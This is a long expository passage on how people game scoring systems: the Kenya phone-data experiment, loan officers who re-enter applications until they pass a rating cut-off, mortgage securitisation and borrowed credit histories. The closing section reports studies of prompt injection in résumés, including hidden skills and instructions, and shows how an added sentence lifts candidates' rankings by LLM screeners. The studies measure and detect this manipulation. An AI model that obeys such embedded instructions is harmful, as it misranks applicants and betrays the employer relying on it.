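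In some weeks, participants received the same pay whatever they did, which showed how they behaved without incentives. In others, the app offered each person a random rate for a random behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few offers penalised a behaviour instead. Because the offers were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the payments. In the model, people shift a behaviour by b/c, so dividing the payment rate b by the average shift estimates c.

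| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra per week if each one earns a cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received between 6pm and 10pm | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

As one would expect, texts were easier to manipulate than calls. Texts are cheap to send, and friends can send them back, while calls cost more and need somebody to answer. More complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were much harder to change than simple counts. But some of the individual estimates are rough. A direct comparison of weeks with and without payment suggests that paying a cent per text produced 25 extra texts, with a standard error of 16.

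Paying people for one behaviour sometimes changed another. People who earned money for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most of these side effects were too small or uncertain to measure, so the researchers left them out of the model.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 per cent easier than the rest, but observed traits like this left most of the variation unexplained. Overall, someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. People differed most on the behaviours that were easiest to change on average. Texting therefore adds more noise to a score than calling does, so a designer has a reason to give it less weight even if it predicts well.

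Two of the model's assumptions held up fairly well. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as quadratic costs imply, although people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards. The spread between people also grew roughly in proportion to how easy a behaviour was to change.

Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no dataset that recorded how a real population's data change when the model changes. This experiment measured part of that relationship, for simple rules and one group of people over a few months.

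Most designers could not run a trial like this, so the researchers also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. Thirteen were experts in relevant fields, and the rest were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They generally overestimated how easy behaviours were to change, and their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Even so, in simulations based on the measured responses, a rule trained on the guesses achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement in predicting income, though it made practically no difference to predictions of intelligence. This is more encouraging than Levanon and Rosenfeld's finding that a bad guess about how hard features are to change can be worse than ignoring gaming. Rough guesses may be enough if they identify the few features that are very easy to change.

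### Standard and robust rules in use

In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed from their phone use that they had a certain trait, such as a high income or above-average intelligence. Participants were randomly assigned a standard or a robust rule, and whether the app disclosed it was also random. When the app disclosed the rule, participants saw how much each behaviour counted and could try out different amounts of each behaviour in a calculator.

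The standard rules came from LASSO, a common method that selects a few useful features but doesn't account for people changing their behaviour in response. Each rule used at most three behaviours. For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents per call made and 0.07 per text received, and deducted 0.40 per text sent. The robust rule lowered the amount per call to 0.54 cents and the deduction per text sent from 0.40 to 0.11 cents. It also replaced the amount added for texts received with a small deduction for evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

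The next table shows the average over all the traits. The error is the typical gap, in dollars, between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known their true traits.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error if nobody responds | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Error with the rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Error with the rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23 per cent and the robust rule's by 11 per cent. Switching from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed robust one increased error by only 9.3 per cent. With disclosure, the robust rule's error was 11 per cent lower than the standard rule's, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce (p = 0.021). For income alone, the robust rule's error was 5 per cent lower, which could easily be due to chance.

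The estimates have changed between versions of the paper. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) put the losses from disclosure at 23 and about 8 per cent. The 2023 version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, put them at 17 and 6 per cent. The 2026 appendix repeats the errors behind the latest figures, 23 and 9.3 per cent.

A check in the same appendix makes the harm from disclosure less certain. It leaves out participants who had earlier earned money for changing the behaviours that a rule used, since they may have had practice or a hint about what counted. Without them, the standard rule had an error of $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when disclosed, and the robust rule had errors of $4.41 and $4.11, so disclosure appears to have reduced the errors. This is weak evidence that disclosure helps, because the estimates for hidden rules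 are imprecise in this smaller sample, but it is a reason not to rely on the 23 per cent. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was still about 12 per cent lower than the standard rule's.

The researchers also favoured traits for which the two methods produced clearly different rules. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are sensitive to manipulation, so the benefit for an average rule may be smaller. The phone data explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence, so for those traits even a rule that nobody gamed would have been barely more accurate than paying everyone the same amount. Much of the robust rule's benefit probably came from not adding new errors to a weak prediction.

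Designers can use measurements of how easily people can manipulate each feature to estimate the effect of disclosing a rule before they disclose it. For the robust rules, the model predicted that disclosure would raise the error by 9.8 per cent, and it rose by 9.3 per cent. The model was much less accurate for the standard rules, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. The method may therefore work mainly because it avoids rules that people could game heavily, even when it overestimates how much they would do so.

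### When disclosure makes gaming possible

Designers often give gaming as a reason for keeping rules secret. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that designers overstate this danger and that disclosure allows harmful gaming only in a fairly narrow range of cases. A bank can safely tell applicants that it counts their age or past defaults, because they can't change either. If it discloses that it counts debt, and applicants respond by paying off their debts, the bank benefits. Disclosure does harm only when people learn something new from it about a feature that they can easily change without becoming more likely to repay, and that the bank can't check.

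Cofone and Strandburg also point out that a designer's interest in secrecy may differ from the public's. A hidden rule protects a bank from criticism and competition as well as from gaming, but applicants can't spot errors in a rule they have never seen, or learn how to become better borrowers. European data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, so complete secrecy is not always allowed.

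Disclosure has clearly led to gaming in some cases. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of a Colombian welfare programme in which local officials learned the formula for deciding who was poor enough to qualify. The manipulation that followed was worth about 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. Officials could alter the records directly, and people reportedly hid assets and borrowed and lent children. Cofone and Strandburg's argument allows for secrecy in cases like this.

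The Kenya experiment also tested disclosure under unfavourable conditions. Participants could easily change nearly all the features in the rules, and no change could improve the target, since sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer. A lender that counted confirmed income and past repayments would probably lose less by publishing its rule.

Secrecy made it harder for participants to game the app. When they didn't know the rule, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction. For example, someone who wanted to look rich might send more texts when the rule penalised texting. When participants knew the rule, 75 per cent of the changes went in the right direction. The overall pattern is clear, although most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

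### People who learn a hidden rule

Participants had only a week with each hidden rule and little chance to learn it. Real applicants can compare results with friends, hire brokers or, like the fraudster with 30 SIM cards, run their own experiments. They may also guess the rule from the questions they are asked. Björkegren and colleagues cite a trial in Indonesia in which a census asked some households whether they owned a flat-screen television. In a later survey, people in places where the census had asked this reported 16 per cent fewer flat-screen televisions, apparently to look poorer.

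In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues study people who learn an approximate version of a hidden rule from examples. When a designer hides a rule that was designed with gaming in mind, they call the extra error that results from hiding it the *price of opacity*, and they give a condition under which it is above zero. The earlier bank can illustrate this. Its applicants repay if they start above 50, and they will add up to 20 points to get a loan.

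| What applicants do | Judged correctly at a threshold of 50 | Judged correctly at a threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Know the threshold | 80% | 100% |
| Aim for 60 | 90% | 80% |
| Aim for 75 | 100% | 95% |
| Don't respond | 100% | 80% |

At a threshold of 70, the bank relies on good applicants to add the points they need. If the bank hides the threshold and applicants aim for 60, it rejects everyone who starts between 50 and 70, although they would all have repaid. If applicants aim for 75, those who start between 50 and 55 give up because they can't reach it. A bank that has raised its threshold to allow for gaming should therefore publish it. A bank that keeps its threshold at 50 benefits from secrecy until people work out the rule, and then loses accuracy without warning.

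In the main Kenya results, the robust rule did better hidden than disclosed, so the price of opacity was negative. That rule was graded, with no threshold for people to find. In the smaller sample it did better disclosed, so the experiment is inconclusive.

A rule that only some people know can be worse than one that everyone or no one knows. In the model with the weight b, suppose that b is 1 and everyone has a c of 1. If the rule is public, everyone shifts by 1, the designer subtracts a constant, and the error is zero. If nobody knows the rule, nobody shifts, and the error is also zero. But if half the people know it, only they shift, and the error is 0.25. Unequal knowledge adds error just as unequal ability does. It is also unfair if the people who know the rule are those who can afford a broker. Developers who keep tests for AI systems secret face a similar risk of leaks.

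Björkegren and colleagues note that uncertainty can also discourage gaming, because people who dislike risk will put less effort into changing a feature if they are unsure how much it counts. A designer could exploit this by describing the rule vaguely, but people would then not know how they are scored, which defeats much of the purpose of disclosing it.

### Using chance instead of secrecy

A designer can publish a rule in full and still make gaming pointless by leaving part of the decision to chance. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg judge a rule by its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on changing their features. They prove that the best rule by this standard has to accept some people with a probability between 0 and 1.

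Suppose the bank announces that it will reject everyone who scores 40 or less and accept everyone who scores 60 or more, and that between those scores the chance of a loan rises from zero by five percentage points per point. An extra point costs 0.05 and adds at most 0.05 to the chance of a loan worth 1, so nobody gains by buying points and nobody spends anything. The bank wrongly accepts a quarter of applicants between 40 and 50 and wrongly rejects a quarter of those between 50 and 60, so it judges 95 per cent of all applicants correctly.

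| Rule | Accuracy | Spending by qualified people, per applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Threshold of 70 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Chance rising from 40 to 60 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

The bank could get the same result by drawing a threshold between 40 and 60 at random for each applicant, much as Zuo and Khalili propose. Applicants could know everything about the procedure except the number drawn. Some would object that two people with a score of 50 can get different answers by luck. But under a fixed threshold of 70, a small difference in starting scores could decide who got a loan.

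Braverman and Garg point out a more serious weakness, which is that the bank will be tempted to abandon the rule. Because nobody games it, everyone above 50 in the bank's records repays and nobody below 50 does, so a fixed threshold of 50 would fit those records perfectly. Once the bank adopts that threshold, people start gaming it and accuracy falls to 80 per cent.

Since institutions may not keep to a random rule, Braverman and Garg also consider making the features themselves noisier, for instance with a less exact test. They find that this sometimes improves both accuracy and fairness between groups that differ in how easily they can game the features. But in the example with four weights, where the rule has no cut-off, adding noise with a variance of 0.5 to the feature makes retraining settle at a weight of 0.55 and raises the error from 0.318 to about 0.45. People put less effort into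 gaming, but the feature also gives the designer less information about them.

### A lender that gains by using less data

Lenders can also protect themselves from temptation by limiting the data they receive. When the earlier bank started with a threshold of 50 and retrained, it stopped at 60 and judged 90 per cent of applicants correctly. Suppose it instead asks the credit bureau only whether an applicant's score is at least 70. This effectively fixes the threshold at 70, so the bank makes no mistakes, even though it has less information. However, the social burden on qualified applicants is higher.

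Competition makes such restraint harder. A rival that accepted scores of 60 would attract good borrowers who don't want to buy the extra ten points. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a single designer may be able to commit to a rule for search engines, Amazon's product rankings or government targeting. In lending and college admissions, however, competition may lead lenders and colleges to use credit scores and test scores in whatever way looks best once they have the data. Frankel and Kartik say government policy or collusion might improve accuracy in such markets. A regulator might, for example, limit how much any lender can rely on an easily manipulated feature, so that no lender loses customers by being the only one to hold back.

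## What happened when credit scores became targets

The Kenya experiment involved no loans, so it couldn't measure how gaming affects repayment. Some lenders' records can be used to measure this because they contain both the features behind each decision and the later defaults. In the best-documented case, the bank's own staff changed the features.

### Loan officers who changed the application until it passed

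*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied consumer loans at a major European bank that had taken all discretion away from its loan officers. An officer typed in the applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than a fixed cut-off, the system rejected the application and the officer couldn't overrule it. But she could change the details and ask for a new rating.

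Loan officers had a reason to change applications. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Managers also ranked them against each other at least once a week. Officers earned a higher fee when a loan had a better rating, but the average fee for getting a loan approved was about 20 times the gain from one extra grade. Almost all the benefit of changing an application therefore came from getting it past the cut-off.

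The records cover 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010, and 442,255 attempts at scoring them, an average of 1.83 each. One application had 69 attempts. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, but a little-used risk-management system stored them all. Officers generally didn't know this, so the records show what they did when they thought their earlier attempts weren't saved.

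On 1 January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged.

| Rating on the first attempt | Average attempts, cut-off at 14 | Average attempts, cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

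Under the old rule, the number of attempts jumped between starting scores of 14 and 15. The jump moved to between 11 and 12 under the new rule. Officers also made fewer attempts on applications that started at 15 or 16, which were now further from passing.

In one application from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000, and the loan officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and existing debts of €23,000. The rating was 12, one grade short of the cutoff. The officer raised the income to €1,950, which didn't change the rating, then cut the debts to €10,000, which brought it to 11. Before booking the loan, she tried debts of €19,000, which failed, so she returned to €10,000 and booked it, 13 minutes after the first attempt. The final figure is unlikely to have been the correction of a typing error.

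Most cases are less blatant, and an officer might recheck a rejected application in good faith. If all the rechecking were in good faith, applications with many attempts should be no riskier than others with the same final rating. To test this, Berg and colleagues compared the share of each group that defaulted within a year.

| Final rating | Cut-off at the time | Defaults, one or two attempts | Defaults, more than two attempts |
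|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14 | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| 12 | 14 | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| 13 | 14 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| **14** | **14** | **7.1%** | **12.1%** |
| 9 | 11 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 11 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| **11** | **11** | **7.8%** | **10.1%** |

The difference is clearly more than chance only at the two cut-offs, shown in bold. A rating of 11 is a useful check because it appears both before and after it became a cut-off. Many attempts meant little when 11 was a comfortable pass, but they were a warning sign once it was the worst rating that could still get a loan.

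Defaults at a rating of 11 also rose among loans with only one or two attempts, from 4.7 to 7.8 per cent. The recession probably explains much of this, since defaults also rose at ratings of 9 and 10, though proportionally less. Some officers may also have known which figure to change and needed only one more try. Across all loans, after controlling for the rating, the customer and the officer, going from one attempt to 2.6 added 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to an average default rate of 2.5 per cent.

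Between the first and last attempts, the part of the rating that officers could edit, based on income, spending, assets and debts, improved. The parts based on the credit bureau's score and the customer's account history hardly changed. Lowering the recorded debts or spending predicted default, while raising the recorded income or assets did not. Berg and colleagues explain that an officer must document extra income but can reduce someone's recorded debts by leaving one out. Attempts made in quick succession also predicted default.

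The rating from the first attempt predicted default, and any later improvement in it added no information, as one would expect from gaming.

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) published the study seven years later as *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*. The sample is still almost a quarter of a million applications, and the main finding is the same. The article also reports that volume bonuses lowered the bank's return on equity, its profit as a share of shareholders' money, by 1.5 percentage points. That is a large effect given that only about 16 per cent of applications that failed at first, or roughly 2 per cent of all applications, had a passing rating by the last attempt.

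The working paper and the article differ slightly on who manipulated the scores. In the working paper, officers with poor results over the previous three months made more attempts, but this link disappeared when the researchers compared each officer only with herself at other times. The article reports manipulation across officers generally, and weak performers did more of it towards the end of the year, presumably because their annual targets were nearly due.

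### Trying again as a form of search

Like an optimiser, an officer who works this way changes an input, reads the new score and keeps the change if it helps. The scoring rule stays fixed while she searches, and each attempt takes seconds. Unlike the applicants in most models of strategic classification, she doesn't need to know the rule, because she can find a passing set of inputs by trial and error.

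Repeated attempts can defeat a score even if nobody lies outright. Suppose an applicant's living costs are partly guesswork, and someone who deserves a failing 12 gets a passing 11 on one attempt in five. If officers get one attempt, 20 per cent of such applicants pass. If officers make a fresh guess after every rejection, 67 per cent pass within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). Every guess could be reasonable, and the error would still arise because officers stop only when the applicant passes. This is the regressional failure described earlier, with the extra draws coming from the officer's repeated guesses.

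Officers at the European bank made few attempts, averaging about three even just below the cut-off. At the cut-off, many attempts were associated with a default rate two to five percentage points higher. An AI system in training makes far more attempts to increase its reward, but the damage doesn't necessarily grow in proportion.

If the bank had based its loan decisions on the first rating, officers would have had every reason to adjust the figures before entering them. Berg and colleagues checked whether officers were already doing this by looking for an unusual number of first ratings just inside the cut-off, and found no sign of it. But officers had no need to adjust their first attempt, since they could always make another. A limit on attempts would still have helped somewhat, because officers would have had to guess how much adjustment was enough.

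### What changes when the pay changes

Everyone at the European bank had the same kind of bonus, so we can't tell from its records how the officers would have behaved without one. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) had a better test, a controlled experiment in which a lender moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay by volume. Loan originations rose by 31 per cent, the average loan was 15 per cent larger, and the default rate rose by 28 per cent. About a tenth of the loans made under the new scheme were probably worth less than they cost. Bad loans were more common at the end of the month.

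This experiment is mostly evidence about motive. The officers there influenced approval through their recommendations, and Agarwal and Ben-David attribute the losses to lax approval and aggressive terms, not to edited inputs. Still, the experiment makes the explanation for the European bank more convincing, because a change in pay alone led to more lending and worse loans.

Both lenders in effect used two proxies. The rating or recommendation was a proxy for repayment, and loan volume was a proxy for the officer's contribution to the business. Officers at the European bank earned their bonuses on volume, so they did just enough work to get a rating that let the loan through and didn't try to maximise it.

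Requiring a second person to approve ratings creates its own problems. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) studied small-business lending in which credit officers had to approve the ratings that loan officers proposed. Loan officers proposed inflated ratings, and the credit officers expected this and partly reversed it. This is roughly what the bank with the threshold of 70 did in the theory of strategic classification, and it probably has the same drawback, which is that a client whose loan officer reports honestly may be marked down along with the rest.

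### Subprime lenders and the information that investors never saw

American mortgage lenders could meet a credit score requirement without changing any data. In *securitisation*, a lender sells its loans to investors, who bear the loss if borrowers default. Investors see what the lender reports, such as the borrower's credit score (usually the FICO score) and the *loan-to-value ratio*, the size of the loan compared with the value of the home. The lender may also have noticed that the borrower's job looks insecure, or that the valuation of the house is too high. Economists call this *soft information* because a third party can't verify it.

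A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to investigate the borrower, but one that sells the loan gets the same price whatever it would have found, so it has little reason to pay for an investigation.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied securitised subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation grew, lenders came to set interest rates using only the variables they reported to investors, and ignored other information that mattered for repayment. In a draft with the same title, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) found that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 per cent in 2006. Rates for borrowers with the same credit score also became more alike, particularly when the score was low.

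This changed how likely a borrower with a given score was to default, even though treating similar-looking borrowers more consistently could seem like progress. Suppose 100 people apply with the same credit score, and 20 of them would default. A lender that interviews them might spot 15 of the 20 and turn them away, so 5 of its 85 loans go bad, about 6 per cent. A lender that skips the interviews lends to all 100, and 20 per cent go bad. A model fitted to the first lender's loans would predict a 6 per cent default rate for the second lender's too, because the applicants' scores are the same.

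Rajan and colleagues found this pattern in real loans. They fitted a default model to mortgages from 1997–2000, when lenders sold fewer of them, and used it to predict defaults on later ones. The model underestimated defaults, and by more as securitisation increased. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, the borrowers a lender would have learned most about from an interview. They were smaller for loans with full documents on the borrower's job, income and assets, where a lender had less left to discover.

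Falling house prices can't fully explain the model's errors, because it already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001–2004, while prices were rising. They surely mattered for the later loans, and the researchers accept that falling prices may hit borrowers with low credit scores hardest, which would produce some of the same pattern. They refitted the model as new data came in and added the change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan. About half of the error remained. They also fitted a model to some of the early loans and tested it on others from 1999 and 2000, before the boom in securitisation. Its errors averaged about zero, so the method doesn't produce the failure by itself.

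Half of the error is still a large share to attribute to lenders' behaviour, and the evidence is circumstantial. It comes from where the errors appeared, since there are no records of which interviews lenders skipped. I would guess that some of the remaining half reflects other changes in the mortgage market.

Rajan and colleagues present their result as a case of the Lucas critique, because the model's fixed numbers described lending under an arrangement that no longer existed. The rating agency Standard & Poor's recognised this late, and in November 2007 it raised its model's predicted defaults for loans without documents by about 60 per cent.

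### Borrowed credit histories

Borrowers can also raise their scores using somebody else's record. An American cardholder can add an *authorised user*, who can spend on the card but isn't liable for the debt. The account's whole history then appears on the authorised user's credit record, so a 20-year-old can acquire a 15-year record of on-time payments.

Since 1975, lenders have had to consider a spouse's accounts, because women had complained that accounts they shared with their husbands appeared only in the husband's name. Credit bureaus' records don't generally show which authorised users are spouses, so scoring models treated all authorised users alike. From 2007, companies began to sell places as authorised users on strangers' accounts, a practice known as *piggybacking*. The buyer never received the card or its number.

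*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a study by Federal Reserve staff, estimated how much a buyer could raise their credit score. It added an imaginary account to each of 232,467 real credit records from 2003. The account was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, almost no balance and no missed payments. The study's scores are percentile ranks, so gaining one point means overtaking one per cent of the population.

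The average gain from piggybacking was 6.9 points, and people with little credit history benefited more than people with recent missed payments. People with at most two accounts of their own rose from 44.6 to 64.0, and those whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up into the near-prime range, but only about 8 per cent of those with two or more recent missed payments did.

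These are simulated gains from an unusually good account, and the study doesn't follow anyone who bought one. The remedy is also less obvious because the scoring model predicted slightly worse when Avery and colleagues rebuilt it without authorised-user accounts. It fell from 57.1 to 57.0 on a standard measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad. The loss was generally larger for people with short or thin records, who could also gain most by piggybacking. Authorised-user accounts can improve predictions because husbands and wives, or parents and children, often share money, so one person's record helps predict the other's.

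But the data came from 2003 and 2004, before the companies appeared, when most people had the feature for ordinary family reasons. The data can't show how useful the feature would be once strangers were buying it. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, responded by giving these accounts less weight, and the competing VantageScore ignores them.

The personal finance site Money (2026) describes a more recent study of actual borrowers, from Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, that used 16 years of credit records. Young adults who had been authorised users on a relative's card started with scores about 30 points higher than others their age (the average for people in their twenties is about 680). They were also 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage.

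They were also 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who had started with the same score without such help. For those with the longest borrowed histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. The same score therefore meant a higher risk when part of it came from a relative. Borrowed histories weren't assigned at random, so the families may have differed in other ways. But one would expect a relative with good credit to help in a bad month, which makes the extra missed payments more striking.

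This doesn't contradict the Federal Reserve study. A feature can deserve some weight in a score and still get too much.

It is less clear how long the advantage lasts. According to Money, the inflated scores fell back within a few years, after the borrowers had obtained their loans. Bach, Campa and colleagues find in *Born to be Subprime* that inherited credit histories raise young people's scores when they enter the market, and that these first scores are very persistent and affect whether those people later have a mortgage. Both could be true if an early loan on good terms helps someone build a real record of repayment, which would be performative prediction in the borrower's favour.

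Access to this advantage is uneven. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reports in *Becoming Credit Visible* that 9.6 per cent of consumers' credit records began when they became an authorised user, and that this was notably less common in poorer neighbourhoods. Most of these families probably weren't trying to game the score. A parent who adds a teenager to a card may want to teach her to handle credit, but her score rises whatever the motive.

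### A loan sold to raise scores

People take out *credit-builder loans* largely to raise their credit scores. The lender typically keeps the money in a locked account while the customer pays instalments, and reports each payment to the credit bureaus. The customer receives the money at the end. The customer also gets a record of regular payment, and perhaps the habit, so the loan could help people game the score, become more reliable borrowers, or both.

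Burke, Jamison and colleagues, in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, tested one such loan by encouraging a randomly chosen group to take it up and comparing that group with the rest. On average the loan had no effect on scores. It caused some customers to fall behind on loans they already had, apparently because they could not manage even a modest extra monthly payment. The effects varied a great deal, above all with how actively people already used instalment credit.

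People who took the loan nevertheless saw their scores improve compared with people who didn't. Since the loan had no average effect, Burke and colleagues conclude that it attracted people whose scores were going to rise anyway. A company could truthfully advertise that its customers' scores go up, and a lender could reasonably treat taking the loan as a good sign, even though the loan had done nothing for the average borrower.

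The trial also found suggestive evidence that the loans made scores worse at predicting default in some cases. This is compatible with an average effect of zero. If some people's scores rise and others' fall for reasons unrelated to their future reliability, the average can stay the same while the scores become less informative.

### Borrowers and intermediaries

The evidence that intermediaries game credit scores is much stronger than the evidence that borrowers do. The European bank's log records changes to individual figures, the jump in attempts moved with the cut-off, and defaults followed the same pattern. The mortgage evidence is less direct but covers a whole market. For borrowers, the Federal Reserve study simulated the gains, the research on young authorised users mostly concerns help from relatives, and the trial of credit-builder loans found no average gain.

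Part of this difference may be real. An officer at the European bank handled 43 applications on average during the study, saw each result immediately and could type in a different figure. A borrower applies rarely, seldom knows the rule and has to wait for the credit bureau to update her record. Similarly, in New York's school exams, teachers could raise a mark to exactly the pass level, but pupils could not. Even borrowers who piggybacked on strangers' credit needed companies to match them with cardholders.

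Record-keeping may also explain part of this. A bank can log every change its staff make, but it can't see the debts an applicant left out or her applications to other banks. Gaming by borrowers could therefore be common and still leave little evidence for researchers.

The standard theory also fits intermediaries badly because it assumes that whoever spends the effort or money to manipulate a score also gets the loan. A loan officer can change a figure with almost no effort or expense, collects a fee and has no further responsibility for the loan. The customer has to make the repayments, and may not know that anyone understated her debts.

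## How job applicants adapt to automated screening

Job applicants write most of what an employer's software reads about them, unlike borrowers, who can't edit their credit records. Screening software typically extracts the text of a résumé and sorts it into fields such as skills, experience and education. It then often compares these fields with the job's requirements by matching keywords or applying simple rules. Some employers also use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to compare or rank applicants.

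An employer can confirm degrees and past jobs, but usually nobody checks a list of skills or an opening summary during screening. An applicant can add a skill in seconds and send the new version to a hundred employers with almost no effort. Like unchecked income on a loan form, a skill on a résumé is easy to claim even if it's false.

### Hidden text in real résumés

Some applicants hide text in their résumés that software can read but people can't see. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for such text in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their main detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 per cent. In over 90 per cent of these, the hidden text was ordinary professional content, most often a list of skills. The rest contained instructions to the screening system. Zhang and colleagues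 call both kinds *prompt injection*, the term for planting text to change what a language model does.

Hidden keywords may work better than hidden instructions. Software that sorts a résumé into fields probably discards an instruction that fits none of them, while a hidden skill gets recorded as one of the applicant's skills. Keywords can also influence older software, which would explain why the researchers found hidden text in résumés from 2019, before employers commonly used language models.

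The study's detailed results show that the share of résumés with hidden text rose and then fell, although its abstract says that hidden text has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In the set of résumés that goes back to 2019, the share stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and was back to 0.67 per cent by the second half of 2025. In a second set, which starts in July 2024, it fell from around 1.5 to 1.0 per cent by late 2025. The estimated number of résumés with hidden text in the second set still grew, because total applications grew faster than the share fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they have no direct evidence for either.

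The main detector uses simple rules to find text that would be practically invisible on the page, then a language model to judge whether each passage is an attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as a leftover from a template. A second, slower detector compares the extracted text with pictures of the pages and looks for anything that appears only in the text. Checking the page matters because a hidden list of skills looks normal as plain text. Two general-purpose prompt injection detectors, which read only the text, found at most 7 per cent of a set of confirmed cases.

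Based on hand-checked samples, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 86 per cent of the main detector's flags are correct, which would reduce the overall share of résumés with hidden text to about 0.9 per cent. They still call their figure a lower bound because the detector may also miss cases. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, but a sample that small could easily contain none even if 1 per cent of those résumés had hidden text. The true share could therefore be twice as high.

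The study can't show whether hidden text helps anyone get a job. The records don't include hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test the tactic on live systems, where it could have harmed real applicants.

### Competition for a fixed number of places

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how inserted text affects a résumé's ranking. They gave a language model an advertisement for an IT support job and ten invented résumés, and asked it to rank the candidates. Then they added a sentence to one or more résumés. The sentence contained no new qualifications, but either praised the candidate or told the model how to rank her.

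The table gives the average number of places the candidate gained when only her résumé had the extra sentence and, in brackets, how often she gained any.

| Candidate | Added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As experienced as all the others | Praise | 4.2 (86%) | 0.6 (7%) |
| As experienced as all the others | Instruction | 4.1 (85%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| In the more experienced half | Praise | 1.5 (59%) | 0.1 (14%) |
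| In the more experienced half | Instruction | 2.0 (79%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| In the less experienced half | Praise | 3.0 (41%) | 0.0 (7%) |
| In the less experienced half | Instruction | 6.5 (93%) | 2.6 (46%) |

When all the candidates were equally experienced, attempts to influence DeepSeek-V3.2 raised a candidate by more than four places on average. The maximum possible average gain was 4.5 places, because the average rank in a pool of ten is 5.5. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, but the model often followed instructions.

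The gains from adding the extra sentence to a résumé shrank as more candidates did so, and were close to zero once about 80 per cent had. Some of this is arithmetic, because whenever one candidate moves up a place, another moves down. If ten equally good candidates apply, and a model always ranks résumés with the sentence above those without it, the only candidate to add it would come first, but would gain no advantage if the other nine added it too.

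| Candidates who add the sentence | Average places they gain | Average places the others lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

These gains, like those in the experiment, are measured against a pool in which nobody uses the tactic. But suppose eight of an applicant's nine rivals add the sentence. She ranks 9.5th on average if she leaves it out and 5th if she adds it. She gains 4.5 places, as many as if she were the only one to add it. In this simple model, the incentive to cheat is therefore just as strong when nearly everybody cheats, even though the applicants as a group gain nothing.

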